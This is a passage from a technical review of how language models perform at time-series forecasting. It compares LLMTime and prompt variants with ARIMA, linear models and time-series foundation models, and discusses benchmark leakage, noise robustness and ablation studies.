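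| Gas furnace CO2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Heart rate | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Monthly milk | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Sunspots | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Wine | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Wool | 1.1 | 0.5 |

In Yin and colleagues' results, LLMTime and ARIMA each beat the other on four series. LLMTime has a slightly lower average MAE (0.110 against 0.117), while the neural networks and the Gaussian process have much higher averages, from 0.152 to 0.165. These results roughly match the ranking from 2023.

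The results of the two re-tests differ most on milk production, where LLMTime's relative error is about ten times larger in one than in the other. Differences in how the researchers configured ARIMA or the language model could explain this gap, but neither set of results distinguishes between these causes. These eight series don't give strong evidence that either method is generally better.

In Cao and Wang's Monash results, LLMTime's squared error was 46 times ARIMA's on Covid deaths and 20 times ARIMA's on FRED-MD, a collection of US economic series. In the five cases where LLMTime won, its largest advantage was a factor of 3.5, on pedestrian counts. Cao and Wang observed that LLMTime did badly on series that rise over time. Its airline forecast started well and then dropped sharply, even though Gruver and colleagues had used the same series to illustrate how well GPT-3 continues a trend.

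### Newer specialised models and a simple linear forecaster

Park and colleagues asked whether earlier tests had compared LLMTime with strong enough alternatives. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and five LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The alternatives included PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer, neural networks from 2023 and 2024 designed for forecasting.

Park and colleagues used the same five Informer datasets. For exchange rates, weather and ETTm2 (the transformer measurements), each method received 384 past steps and forecast 192. For electricity and traffic, each method received 96 and forecast 48. They again scored only the last window, which gave 1,219 forecasts, one for each variable. They trained each specialised model five times with different random starting points.

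LLaMA-3.1 70B was about as accurate as Autoformer and FEDformer, two of the baselines used in 2023, which agrees with the original finding. But the newer specialised models were more accurate than every language model, so LLMTime's high ranking on the Informer datasets depended on which baselines it was compared with.

Those specialised models had the full training data, which someone with a new series may not have. Park and colleagues therefore added two single-shot linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S. They trained these only on the history that the language models received. A linear model forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. DLinear-S does this separately for the trend and the seasonal part, then adds the results.

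Park and colleagues cut each history into overlapping pieces to get enough training examples. For ETTm2, each piece covers 192 steps, with 96 as input and the next 96 as the target. A history of 384 steps contains 193 such pieces, so the seven variables provide 7 × 193 = 1,351 examples. The trained model forecasts 96 steps and then uses them to forecast the remaining 96.

The table shows the MAE on normalised data for the three datasets with a horizon of 192 steps.

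| Method | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

GPT-4o's error was 27% to 57% higher than that of the better linear model, and its squared error was 1.8 to 2.5 times as high. It did beat N-BEATS, one of the neural networks from the Darts tests, on all three datasets and ARIMA on two, so it would have looked like a strong forecaster if compared only with those two models.

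The linear models had the advantage of training on all the variables in a dataset together, while the language model received one variable at a time. This could matter a great deal for the traffic dataset, where 862 variables supply 42,238 training examples. It is less likely to explain the result on ETTm2, which has only seven variables.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the last window was unusual. They moved the window through the whole test period in steps of 192 and forecast only the main variable of each dataset. GPT-4o's MAE was 0.339 on ETTm2, against 0.139 for RLinear-S; 0.329 on exchange rates, against 0.273 for DLinear-S; and 0.035 on weather, against 0.024 for RLinear-S. The linear models had lower errors under both procedures, although the size of their lead changed considerably.

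Yin and colleagues' findings seem to contradict these results. LLMTime had a lower MAE than iTransformer on five of their seven long datasets, including 0.069 against 0.257 on traffic. But they forecast only the final steps (96 for most datasets) of one variable per dataset, so each comparison is based on a single forecast. The results of Park and colleagues therefore deserve much more weight.

### Short, clean series

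The language models did better on a set of eight shorter series. Park and colleagues describe these as Monash data, but the number of series and their lengths, from 144 to 900 observations, match those of the Darts collection.

| Method | MAE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.673 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.953 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.701 | 0.960 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.889 |
| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0.880 |
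| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.720 | 1.003 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 1.446 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.888 | 1.537 |

GPT-4o had the lowest MAE, 5% below DLinear-S, but both linear models had a lower squared error than any language model. The language models' typical errors were thus slightly smaller, but their large errors were worse. This fits the use of the sample median as the forecast, which suits absolute error. The linear models would be the better choice even here for someone who can tolerate many small errors but not a few large ones.

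The table also shows clear progress between generations of language models, with MAE falling by 18% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Gruver and colleagues had found that GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, which in 2023 gave reason to suspect that chat training would keep hurting forecasts. These results suggest that later chat models can overcome that problem, at least on short series with little noise. When Park and colleagues added noise to the data, the language models lost much of their accuracy.

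### Claims for better prompts

Several researchers have argued that LLMTime's prompt gives the model too little guidance. It contains only a string of numbers, and chat models often do better on other tasks when a prompt tells them how to proceed. In *LSTPrompt*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the model two kinds of instruction. The first is to split the horizon into a short-term and a long-term part, looking for recent changes in the short-term part and for cycles and statistical properties in the long-term part. The second is to take a "rhythmic breath" every few steps and reconsider its approach. For daily share prices, Liu and colleagues suggest a pause every five steps, or one trading week.

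LSTPrompt had a lower MAE than LLMTime on all 12 combinations of dataset and horizon tested from the Darts, Monash and Informer benchmarks. On the airline series its MAE was 13.0, against 49.0 for LLMTime, and on milk production it was 7.7, against 63.2.

Much of this gain may come from the model rather than the prompt, because Liu and colleagues ran LSTPrompt on GPT-4 and LLMTime on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. They chose the model they considered most suitable for each method. This is a sensible way to compare complete forecasting systems, but it does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

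A smaller test on share prices gives better evidence about the instructions. Compared with a standard prompt, splitting the horizon reduced the average error by 26.8%, and adding the pauses reduced it by 34.1%. Using both reduced it by 46.7%. These are large improvements, but they come from one kind of data, and Liu and colleagues note that pause length significantly affects accuracy.

Other prompts that ask for reasoning have been less successful. When Park and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe its approach before forecasting, its error with a 384-step history was higher than with the LLMTime prompt on all three datasets. This shows that asking for an explanation does not always improve a forecast, but it does not refute Liu and colleagues, because LSTPrompt is worded differently.

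Yin and colleagues left the wording unchanged and added small amounts of random noise to the history. On the Istanbul traffic series, this cut the MAE from 0.330 to 0.181. Their main tables report the best result across noise levels, but a real forecaster must choose the level before knowing the outcome, so these numbers probably overstate the benefit. It would be fairer to choose the level on a validation period and then report the error on later data.

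### The leading models in 2026

GIFT-Eval is a common benchmark for comparing time-series foundation models. It covers seven fields, such as energy and finance, and ten intervals between observations.

Chen and Wang's review of November 2026 gives scores for several representative models, from results they accessed on 14 July 2026. The scores use quantile loss, which penalises errors on each side of a quantile differently. If a forecaster puts the 90% quantile of sales at 130 and sales turn out to be 150, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If sales are 110, the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, because most outcomes should fall below that quantile.

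For each of 97 tasks, Chen and Wang divide a model's loss by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. They then take the geometric mean of the 97 ratios,

$$S=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{97}\frac{L_i^{\text{model}}}{L_i^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/97}.$$

| Method | Kind | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Simple rule | 1.000 |
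| Auto-ARIMA | Statistical | 0.912 |
| DeepAR | Trained neural network | 0.853 |
| DLinear | Trained linear model | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | Trained neural network | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Time-series foundation model | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time-series foundation model | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Time-series foundation model | 0.485 |

The three foundation models have similar scores, which are much better than those of the other models in the table. Chronos-2's score is 43% lower than DLinear's and 47% lower than that of Auto-ARIMA, which chooses its own settings. The table includes only selected models, so others on the full leaderboard may rank higher, and developers keep submitting new ones.

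None of the listed methods writes numbers as text for an unmodified language model, so the table does not directly show where LLMTime would rank. Comparisons with linear models give indirect evidence. GPT-4o was less accurate than linear models that Park and colleagues had trained on a single history, and on GIFT-Eval a linear model with ordinary training is much less accurate than Chronos-2. The two comparisons use different datasets, measures and training procedures, so they don't give a single ranking, but they make it unlikely that GPT-4o with LLMTime's prompt would match the leading foundation models.

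Liu and colleagues compared LLMTime directly with older foundation models. The original TimesFM had a lower MAE than LLMTime on all 12 benchmark combinations, with 14.8 against 49.0 on the airline series and 0.24 against 0.71 for 192 steps of ETTm1. On newer data, LLMTime beat another foundation model, LPTM, in 8 of 12 combinations, including all four for weather, but lost at the longer horizons for influenza and share prices.

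These tests don't show how well the general models of late 2026 would do. Park and colleagues stopped at GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1. Yin and colleagues used nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Qwen3-4B, and avoided newer ones because of the cost. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o suggests that a current model would do better than any of these. It would have to do much better to match the specialised models, which have also improved since 2023. A fair test would give a current language model and Chronos-2 the same histories, with no text for either, and score their complete forecast distributions over many windows.

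### What an average hides

A model that halves the naive forecaster's loss on each of two tasks has a geometric mean loss ratio of 0.5. A model with ratios of 0.25 and 1.0 gets the same score, although it is no better than the naive forecaster on the second task. Someone who cares about the second task should prefer the first model, but would have to look at the individual results to see this.

LLMTime's results on Informer were similarly uneven. Its average there is useful evidence that the approach works on more than one kind of data, but would be a poor guide to its error on next month's electricity demand.

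The overall result also depends on how the datasets are combined. For Monash, Gruver and colleagues describe dividing each method's MAE by the error from repeating the last observed value. They note that this gives heavy weight to datasets where methods do much better or much worse than that simple forecast. Elsewhere they describe dividing by the lowest error among the alternatives instead, which would weight the datasets differently.

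The choice of datasets can have an even larger effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Roque and colleagues, who found that a researcher could make 46% of the models each appear to be the best by picking four favourable datasets. Many comparisons of language models use only a handful of datasets, so ranking first in one of them is weak evidence unless the margin is large and other researchers replicate the result.

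An average over 97 tasks is much harder to manipulate in this way. It supports general claims, such as that Chronos-2 is a better default than ARIMA for a new series of unknown type. It cannot replace a test on the series at hand, because a model with a very good average may still lose to a simple rule on some series.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

A high score is weaker evidence of forecasting ability if the test data was in the model's training data. The Darts and Monash series have been public for years, and a model that has memorized the airline series can reproduce its continuation without forecasting it.

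Gruver and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that GPT-3 had memorised the benchmark series. Their format of separated digits is unlikely to appear in ordinary text, and models mostly memorise material that occurs many times. The second reason is weak for the airline series, which appears in many statistics tutorials. Rescaling strengthens the first reason because it changes the digits themselves, so a memorised copy of the original numbers would be of little direct use.

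GPT-3 also forecast three series recorded after its training data ended in September 2021: the Istanbul traffic index, Turkish electricity use and the 2022 share price of the chipmaker TSMC. Each method predicted the last 30 observations, and GPT-3 was competitive with or better than the alternatives on all three series. Yin and colleagues later found that LLMTime had a lower MAE than the five conventional methods on TSMC and electricity, but came third on traffic, behind a neural network and ARIMA.

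The TSMC comparison provides little evidence of forecasting skill. ARIMA had an MAE of 0.584, against 0.016 for LLMTime and 0.018 for N-HiTS, another of the neural networks from the Darts tests. An error that large suggests the ARIMA model failed completely. A forecast that repeats the last price would have been a more informative baseline.

Newer language models may have trained on the three series, since they end in 2022 and 2023 and anyone can download them. Yin and colleagues therefore created two new datasets. One contains artificial series drawn from six kinds of random process. The other contains share index values from 2025, recorded every minute for 6–9 May for the Chinese market and every hour from May to July for the Dow Jones.

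LLMTime, run on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, had a lower MAE than ARIMA on all six kinds of artificial series, with errors of 0.089 to 0.119 against 0.114 to 0.171. Its error was also lower on the Dow Jones (0.020 against 0.033) but higher on the Chinese index (0.011 against 0.006). The model was released long before the dates of the test data, so memorisation of that data cannot explain these results. LLMTime did at least as well against ARIMA here as on the older Darts series, which is good evidence that its earlier results were not mainly due to memorisation.

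The specialised neural networks had errors of about 0.7 to 1.1 on the artificial series, roughly ten times those of LLMTime. This gap seems to reflect a problem with the comparison more than an advantage of language models. On normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, always predicting the average gives an MAE of about 0.8. The networks may therefore have learned almost nothing, or their errors may be on a different scale from those of ARIMA and LLMTime. The comparison between LLMTime and ARIMA is more believable.

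Memorisation is a more serious concern for LSTPrompt, whose prompts mention the dataset and instruct the model to use knowledge of the field. Its largest gains over LLMTime on Darts came on the airline and milk series, both familiar from statistics teaching, where its error was 73% and 88% lower. On daily US births, its error was only 7% lower. This is consistent with GPT-4 recognising the famous series, though GPT-4 might also be better at continuing strong seasonal patterns.

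To test whether memorization explained LSTPrompt's advantage over LLMTime, Liu and colleagues used influenza, share price and weather data from after June 2023. LSTPrompt won in 11 of 12 combinations and tied in the other, so memorization cannot explain all of its advantage. The advantage could still be due to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### Leakage in time-series foundation models

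Time-series foundation models have the same problem, often more directly, because their developers train them on the kind of data that benchmarks use. Meyer and colleagues found that 22 published models used 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were trained on the Australian electricity data, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it as supposedly new data.

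Such overlaps are hard to find because datasets change names and formats. One Monash dataset contains Australian electricity values divided by 1,000. Another electricity dataset appears as "Electricity" in one archive and "ECL" in another. Meyer and colleagues also found that TimesFM's developers seem to have used an hourly traffic dataset for both training and testing. In documented cases, leaked test data improved scores by more than 50%.

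Benchmark designers have responded by separating training data from test data in advance. GIFT-Eval comes with its own training collection of about 230 billion values and keeps a different set for testing, but developers can still train on other data. Chen and Wang report that the foundation models in the table above were submitted with a declaration of no leakage, but that nobody has independently audited the complete training data.

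A model that was not trained on the test series can still benefit from related series that cover the same period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on bus, train and road traffic in Madrid and then forecast metro journeys. The MAE was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period and 248 when it continued through the test period, although the model never received any metro data. It could effectively learn from the other series which days would be busy.

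Meyer and colleagues tested whether this could also happen when related series make up only a small part of the training data. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. The MAE up to 1 May was about 217 when the training indices ended in December 2019 and about 190 when they continued through 2020. This advantage appeared in eight of ten runs and disappeared after the crash, when both versions had errors of about 108.

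This kind of leakage could make foundation models look more accurate than they would be in real use, where no related series from the future is available. Its effect on the GIFT-Eval scores is unknown. Leakage would have to be widespread to explain all of their large lead over older methods, but small differences, such as 0.485 against 0.490, could easily be due to something other than forecasting skill.

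Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on values from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. A test of GPT-3 against Chronos-2 would then need data from after Chronos-2's training, even though GPT-3's training data ended in 2021. Each new model moves the starting date forward, so benchmark organisers would have to keep collecting new observations and repeating the tests.

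## Controlled experiments on why the method works and where it fails

Benchmark scores show how accurate a forecast is, but not how the model produced it. To find out, researchers have generated series from known rules, added noise to real ones, and removed parts of a model to see whether the error changes.

### Simple rules

Gruver and colleagues attribute LLMTime's success to language models' bias toward simple rules, because such rules can describe the common features of time series. A seasonal series with period $m$ follows $x_t=x_{t-m}$, a linear trend follows $x_{t+1}=x_t+c$, and exponential growth follows $x_{t+1}=c\,x_t$.

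To test for such a preference, Gruver and colleagues generated a noisy series from $f(x)=x+\cos(x)$, which rises with a regular ripple. They ran PySR, a program that searches for formulas that fit data, on the first 70% of the series. PySR could combine the four arithmetic operations with sines, cosines, exponentials and squares. They measured the complexity of each formula by counting its symbols. A straight line needs few symbols but misses the ripple, while a very long formula can fit both the pattern and the noise, and then becomes inaccurate when extended beyond the data. GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to formulas between these extremes.

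A preference for simple rules would produce this result, but the formulas that best balance fit and simplicity are probably also the closest to the true function, so any good forecaster would favour them. A stricter test would use a series where two formulas fit the history equally well and the more complicated one is right. A model that prefers simplicity should get that forecast wrong.

Gruver and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the first 140 time steps of several artificial functions and compared its forecasts with those of ARIMA and a neural network. Overall, GPT-3 assigned considerably higher likelihoods to the true continuations than the other two models did. It had more trouble with exponential growth and with functions that combine several patterns.

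Combined patterns are harder because the model has to do two things at once. To continue 10, 14, 11, 12, 16, 13, it has to find the value three steps back, which is 12, and add 2. Gruver and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to copy a number or add to it in a single pass through the network, but not necessarily do both. GPT-3 handled such combinations only some of the time, and GPT-4 was more consistent. This weakness matters in practice because many monthly sales figures combine a trend with a seasonal pattern.

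Gruver and colleagues propose that letting the model write out intermediate steps might help, but they did not test this on forecasts. Park and colleagues tried a description-first prompt on real data, and it often raised the error.

Another experiment tested whether a model can name the rule behind a series that it can continue. Gruver and colleagues showed GPT-4 the code for their artificial functions and the values of one series, then asked it which function had produced the series. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 did much better than chance, but it was still less reliable at naming patterns than at continuing them. A model's explanation of its forecast may therefore be a poor guide to how it made the forecast.

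### Copying from the history

A language model can continue a seasonal series by copying earlier values, without inferring any rule. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current tokens and copy what came next. This is enough to forecast an exactly repeating series perfectly.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. The method finds the part of the history that most resembles the latest values and repeats what followed. On dynamical systems, whose next state depends on the current one through a fixed rule, it scored higher than leading time-series foundation models while using a tiny fraction of the computation. The result shows that a forecaster can score well on such systems without having learned the rule behind them. It does not directly show what a text model does, because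 the models in the comparison were trained on numbers.

In *LLMs Learn Governing Principles of Dynamical Systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2, without any further training, predicted series from dynamical systems more accurately as the history grew. They interpret this as the model learning the system's rule. Copying could also explain the improvement, because a longer history is more likely to contain an earlier stretch that closely matches the present one.

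Copying whole values cannot fully explain GPT-3's success, though. The function $x+\cos(x)$ keeps rising, so its future values do not appear in its history, and the same is true of a linear trend. GPT-3 forecasts such series successfully, so it must have at least some ability to continue a change as well as a value. Language models most plausibly do both, and copying contributes most when the series is strongly seasonal.

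### Larger models and chat models

Gruver and colleagues compared 11 base models: four sizes of GPT-3, four of LLaMA and three of LLaMA-2. Models with higher accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, tended to forecast the Darts series better. Larger models also do better on MMLU, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of general ability.

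Results from Park and colleagues suggest that forecast accuracy depends on more than model size. On their eight short series, LLaMA-3 8B had an MAE of 0.721, almost the same as the 0.720 of LLaMA-2 70B, which is nearly nine times as large. LLaMA-3 70B did only slightly better, at 0.701.

The pattern did not hold for chat models. GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3 at most language tasks, but its CRPS on Darts was significantly worse. Gruver and colleagues suspect its tokenizer, the lack of token probabilities for tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. OpenAI had found that this training made GPT-4's stated confidence on question-answering tasks match its accuracy less closely. A forecaster with the same problem might produce intervals that are too narrow.

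GPT-4's results fit this explanation fairly well. It did well on the artificial functions, where there is little uncertainty to express, and badly on noisy series. The LLaMA-2 chat models were also less accurate than their base versions, which use the same tokenizer, though larger chat models still did better than smaller ones.

It is unclear whether chat training still hurts forecasts in models from 2025 and 2026. Yin and colleagues ran LLMTime with nine models on a single 96-step stretch of ETTh2. Five chat models had a lower MAE than the older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which scored 0.148. The best were DeepSeek-V3 at 0.065 and Claude 3 Opus at 0.084. GPT-4 scored 0.186, and the small Qwen3-4B, from 2025, scored 0.355. These results show that a chat model can forecast well, but one stretch of one series is too little data to rank nine models, and the test included no base model.

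*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that the problem is more general. The researchers trained Google's language model T5 to forecast numerical series, starting some runs from plain T5 and others from Flan-T5, a version with extra training to follow instructions. Flan-T5 is better at language tasks, but it had a higher forecasting error than plain T5 throughout training.

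Those models had trained on time series before the comparison, and following instructions is only part of what a modern chat model learns. None of these studies compares a base model from 2025 or 2026 with its own chat version on the same digits. Someone with access to both versions of an open model should test both, and there is no good reason to assume that the chat version will forecast worse.

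### What happens when the history is noisy

Park and colleagues noticed that language models did best on series with very little noise, so they added noise to the eight short series in three ways. Gaussian noise adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve, constant noise adds a fixed amount, and "missing" noise replaces a value with a constant, often zero. The table shows the MAE.

| Model | Clean | Gaussian | Constant | Missing |
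|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.744 |

GPT-4's error rose by 5% with Gaussian noise and by 31% with missing values. The error of DLinear-S, one of the single-shot linear models, never rose by more than 1%. GPT-4's slight lead over both linear models on clean data disappeared with every kind of noise.

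The damage varied a great deal between language models. Gaussian noise raised the error of LLaMA-3 8B by 43% but did not affect LLaMA-2 7B. As a result, LLaMA-3 8B was much more accurate than LLaMA-2 7B on clean data but less accurate on noisy data. LLaMA-2 7B was the least accurate model on clean data, which may explain why noise did not make it worse.

A linear model resists noise because it combines many past values in each forecast. If it gives equal weight to 100 values with independent errors, those errors largely cancel, and their combined effect is a tenth as large as a single error. A language model can in principle average too, but LLMTime's prompt doesn't make it do so.

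The missing-value result makes LLMTime look worse than it should, because the missing values appeared as zeros. A sales figure of zero on a day with no record is a false measurement, and a forecaster cannot distinguish it from a real zero. LLMTime's own format marks such gaps as NaN, and LLaMA-2 performed reasonably well with gaps marked this way. The test therefore shows the effect of false zeros, which is useful for anyone with faulty sensors, but not how the method handles known gaps.

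Park and colleagues also tried regular disturbances. Adding a sine wave to the series raised GPT-4o's error from 0.673 to 0.786, and replacing the series with a sine wave raised it to 0.907. The linear models' errors again hardly changed. Park and colleagues say they replaced the entire series, but this can hardly be literally true, because a linear model trained only on an unrelated wave could not forecast the original series as well as before. They also do not report how large the Gaussian noise was, so a forecaster cannot use the table to judge how much noise is too much.

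In tests on artificial functions, GPT-4 continued clean functions on a scale from 0 to 1 almost perfectly. The tests also used noise with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.01, and even the smaller amount made the error clearly larger. The increase looks dramatic partly because the error started near zero.

Park and colleagues suspect that writing numbers as tokens magnifies small changes. A drop from 0.500 to 0.499 changes every digit after the decimal point, although the value has barely moved. They also suspect that noise makes copying harder, because the cycles of a seasonal series no longer contain exactly the same digits. They tested neither mechanism.

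### Filtering the noise out

If noise is the problem, smoothing the history before forecasting should help. Park and colleagues tested a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, and an exponential moving average, which gives most weight to recent values. The table shows the MAE with a history of 384 steps.

| Model and filter | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
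|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no filter | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o, Gaussian | 0.200 | 0.372 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o, moving average | 0.250 | 0.362 | 0.181 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B, no filter | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B, Gaussian | 0.266 | 0.432 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B, moving average | 0.243 | 0.377 | 0.169 |

Filtering lowered the error in six of the twelve cases and raised it in the other six. The largest reduction was 19%, for LLaMA-3.1 70B on exchange rates. With the Gaussian filter, GPT-4o had a slightly lower MAE on ETTm2 than DLinear-S (0.200 against 0.204), but RLinear-S had a lower one still, at 0.182. On every dataset, at least one linear model still outperformed the language models.

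These mixed results are understandable because a filter cannot distinguish noise from a real short-term change. A moving average also lags behind the series, so it can hide a recent turn that the forecast depends on. Park and colleagues' other remedy, longer histories, also did little for the language models.

### When extra noise seems to help

Instead of filtering the history, Yin and colleagues added random noise to it, with a standard deviation between 0.1% and 5% of the series' standard deviation. They then wrote the noisy history in LLMTime's format and took the median of ten forecasts. They argue that the noise stops the model from relying on misleading details in the digits and pushes it towards the underlying pattern.

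They also offer a mathematical argument, but it does not establish that the error falls. With $f$ for the forecast, $h$ for the target and $\tilde x$ for the noisy history, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde x)-h(x)\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)-h(x)\big].$$

The inequality concerns the signed difference between forecast and target, so it can hold even when the forecast gets worse. For example, if the target is 100 and the forecast falls from 90 to 85, the difference falls from −10 to −15. The case for adding noise therefore depends on the experiments.

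With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, noise lowered the MAE at all five levels on each of the five datasets with results for every level. On the carbon dioxide series from a gas furnace, for example, the error fell from 0.160 to 0.106 at a noise level of 1%. On ETTh2, noise lowered the error in 42 of 45 combinations of model and noise level.

But many of these comparisons share the same run without noise. If that run was unlucky, every noise level will look good by comparison. Yin and colleagues report six results for ETTh2 without noise, one for each of their comparisons of noise types. These should differ only by chance, and they range from 0.147 to 0.173.

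They also repeated the ETTh2 test with 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 continuations. The last column of the table averages those five results.

| Noise level | MAE with 10 continuations | Average MAE over the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| 0.1% | 0.146 | 0.133 |
| 0.5% | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| 1% | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 2% | 0.117 | 0.143 |
| 5% | 0.146 | 0.158 |

Yin and colleagues recommend noise of about 0.5% to 2%. On average, the least noise gives the lowest error, and the benefit shrinks steadily as the noise grows. With 10 continuations, 2% is clearly the best level on this series, but its advantage is probably due to chance.

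A 20% reduction from noise of 0.1% is also hard to explain. When the ten airline values from 1949 are written with three decimals and the settings used for GPT-3.5, noise at this level would leave about four in five of the written numbers unchanged and shift most of the others by one in the last digit. Such a small change cannot hide many misleading details, so at least some of the reduction may come from chance in the runs without noise.

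Better evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' tests on artificial data, with 1,000 series for each of six kinds of random process. Adding noise lowered the MAE on all six, by 7% to 17%, and the average fell from 0.102 to 0.091. These results are again for the noise level that worked best, but a modest gain still seems likely, at least for GPT-3.5 on this kind of data.

### Whether the two findings conflict

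For the artificial functions, Park and colleagues used noise levels within the range that Yin and colleagues found helpful, so heavier noise does not explain why their findings differ. A sine wave that fills the range from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01 are roughly 0.3% and 3% of that.

A better explanation is that the series differed before any noise was added. The artificial functions of Park and colleagues contained no noise, and GPT-4's forecasts of them were already almost perfect, so added noise could only make the forecasts worse. Traffic, beer production and gas furnace output already contain random variation, usually far more than 1% of the standard deviation, so a little more hardly changes how difficult they are to forecast.

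The results for the eight short series are harder to reconcile, because both groups used them. Park and colleagues found that Gaussian noise raised GPT-3.5's error by 12%, whereas Yin and colleagues found that noise lowered the error on the three series for which they report results at each noise level. The findings would be consistent if Park and colleagues, who don't report their noise level, used well above 5%, since at 5% the benefit had almost disappeared for two of those three series.

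Yin and colleagues also drew new noise for different forecasts and took the median. Ten slightly different prompts may lead the model to make different mistakes, and taking the median reduces their effect. That would help even if noise made a typical forecast slightly worse. However, noise also lowered the error on ETTh2 when they used a single continuation, which this explanation does not cover. With only one draw at each level, that improvement could also be due to chance.

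In both studies, very small changes to the history can alter the forecast a lot. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ETTh2, adding 0.5% noise cut the MAE from 0.176 to 0.065, while adding 2% raised it to 0.183. A dependable model's forecasts would barely change in either case. Whether noise will help or hurt on a particular series is hard to know in advance, so adding it is worth trying only if a validation period is available to check the result.

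An experiment could settle much of this by giving one model both clean and real series, raising the noise from 0.1% to 50%, and repeating each run many times. It should include a single-shot linear model, which Yin and colleagues left out, so their results do not show that a language model with added noise would beat it.

### Removing the language model

Adapted language models allow a more direct experiment. Researchers can remove the language model, retrain the layers around it and see whether the forecast gets worse.

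Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed or replaced the language model in three well-known forecasting methods. Time-LLM uses LLaMA, while OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2. They trained three simpler versions of each method. One had no language model, one had a single attention layer in its place (attention lets a network combine information from different time steps), and one had a single small transformer block. They tested all of them on 13 datasets using both mean absolute error and squared error, for 26 comparisons per method.

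| Method | Comparisons in which a simpler version was best | Training time on weather data | Training time without the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 3,003 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 12 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 | 152 minutes | 16 minutes |

Three simpler versions competed against one original, so if all four were equally good, a simpler version would come first in about three quarters of the comparisons, or 19.5 of 26. The result for OneFitsAll is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference. The result for Time-LLM is much stronger and suggests that LLaMA made the forecasts slightly worse.

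The differences in computation are clearer. Time-LLM has about 6.6 billion parameters, while its simpler versions average 245,000, and it took 28 times as long as they did to produce a forecast. The difference was much smaller for the methods that use GPT-2. OneFitsAll took 2.3 times as long as its simpler versions, and CALF took 1.2 times as long.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether training on text had given the language model anything useful. They replaced GPT-2's parameters in CALF with random ones before training it on time series. Across eight datasets and two error measures, this version had the lowest error eight times and the original three times. Most differences were very small. On ETTh1, for example, the MAE was 0.428 with random parameters and 0.431 with the original ones.

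Tan and colleagues also shuffled the history. A model that makes good use of the order of events should lose more accuracy from this than one that does not. Shuffling all the time steps of ETTh1 raised the error of Time-LLM by 52% and the errors of its simpler versions by 50% to 56%. Tan and colleagues conclude from such results that the language models had no special ability to represent order. One exception is Time-LLM on weekly influenza figures, where shuffling raised the error by 99%, compared with 73% to 77% for the simpler versions.

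The language models did not clearly help when training data was scarce either. With 10% of the usual data, Time-LLM performed about as well without LLaMA as with it. CALF did worse than its simpler versions in 12 of 14 comparisons.

### A larger study with a different answer

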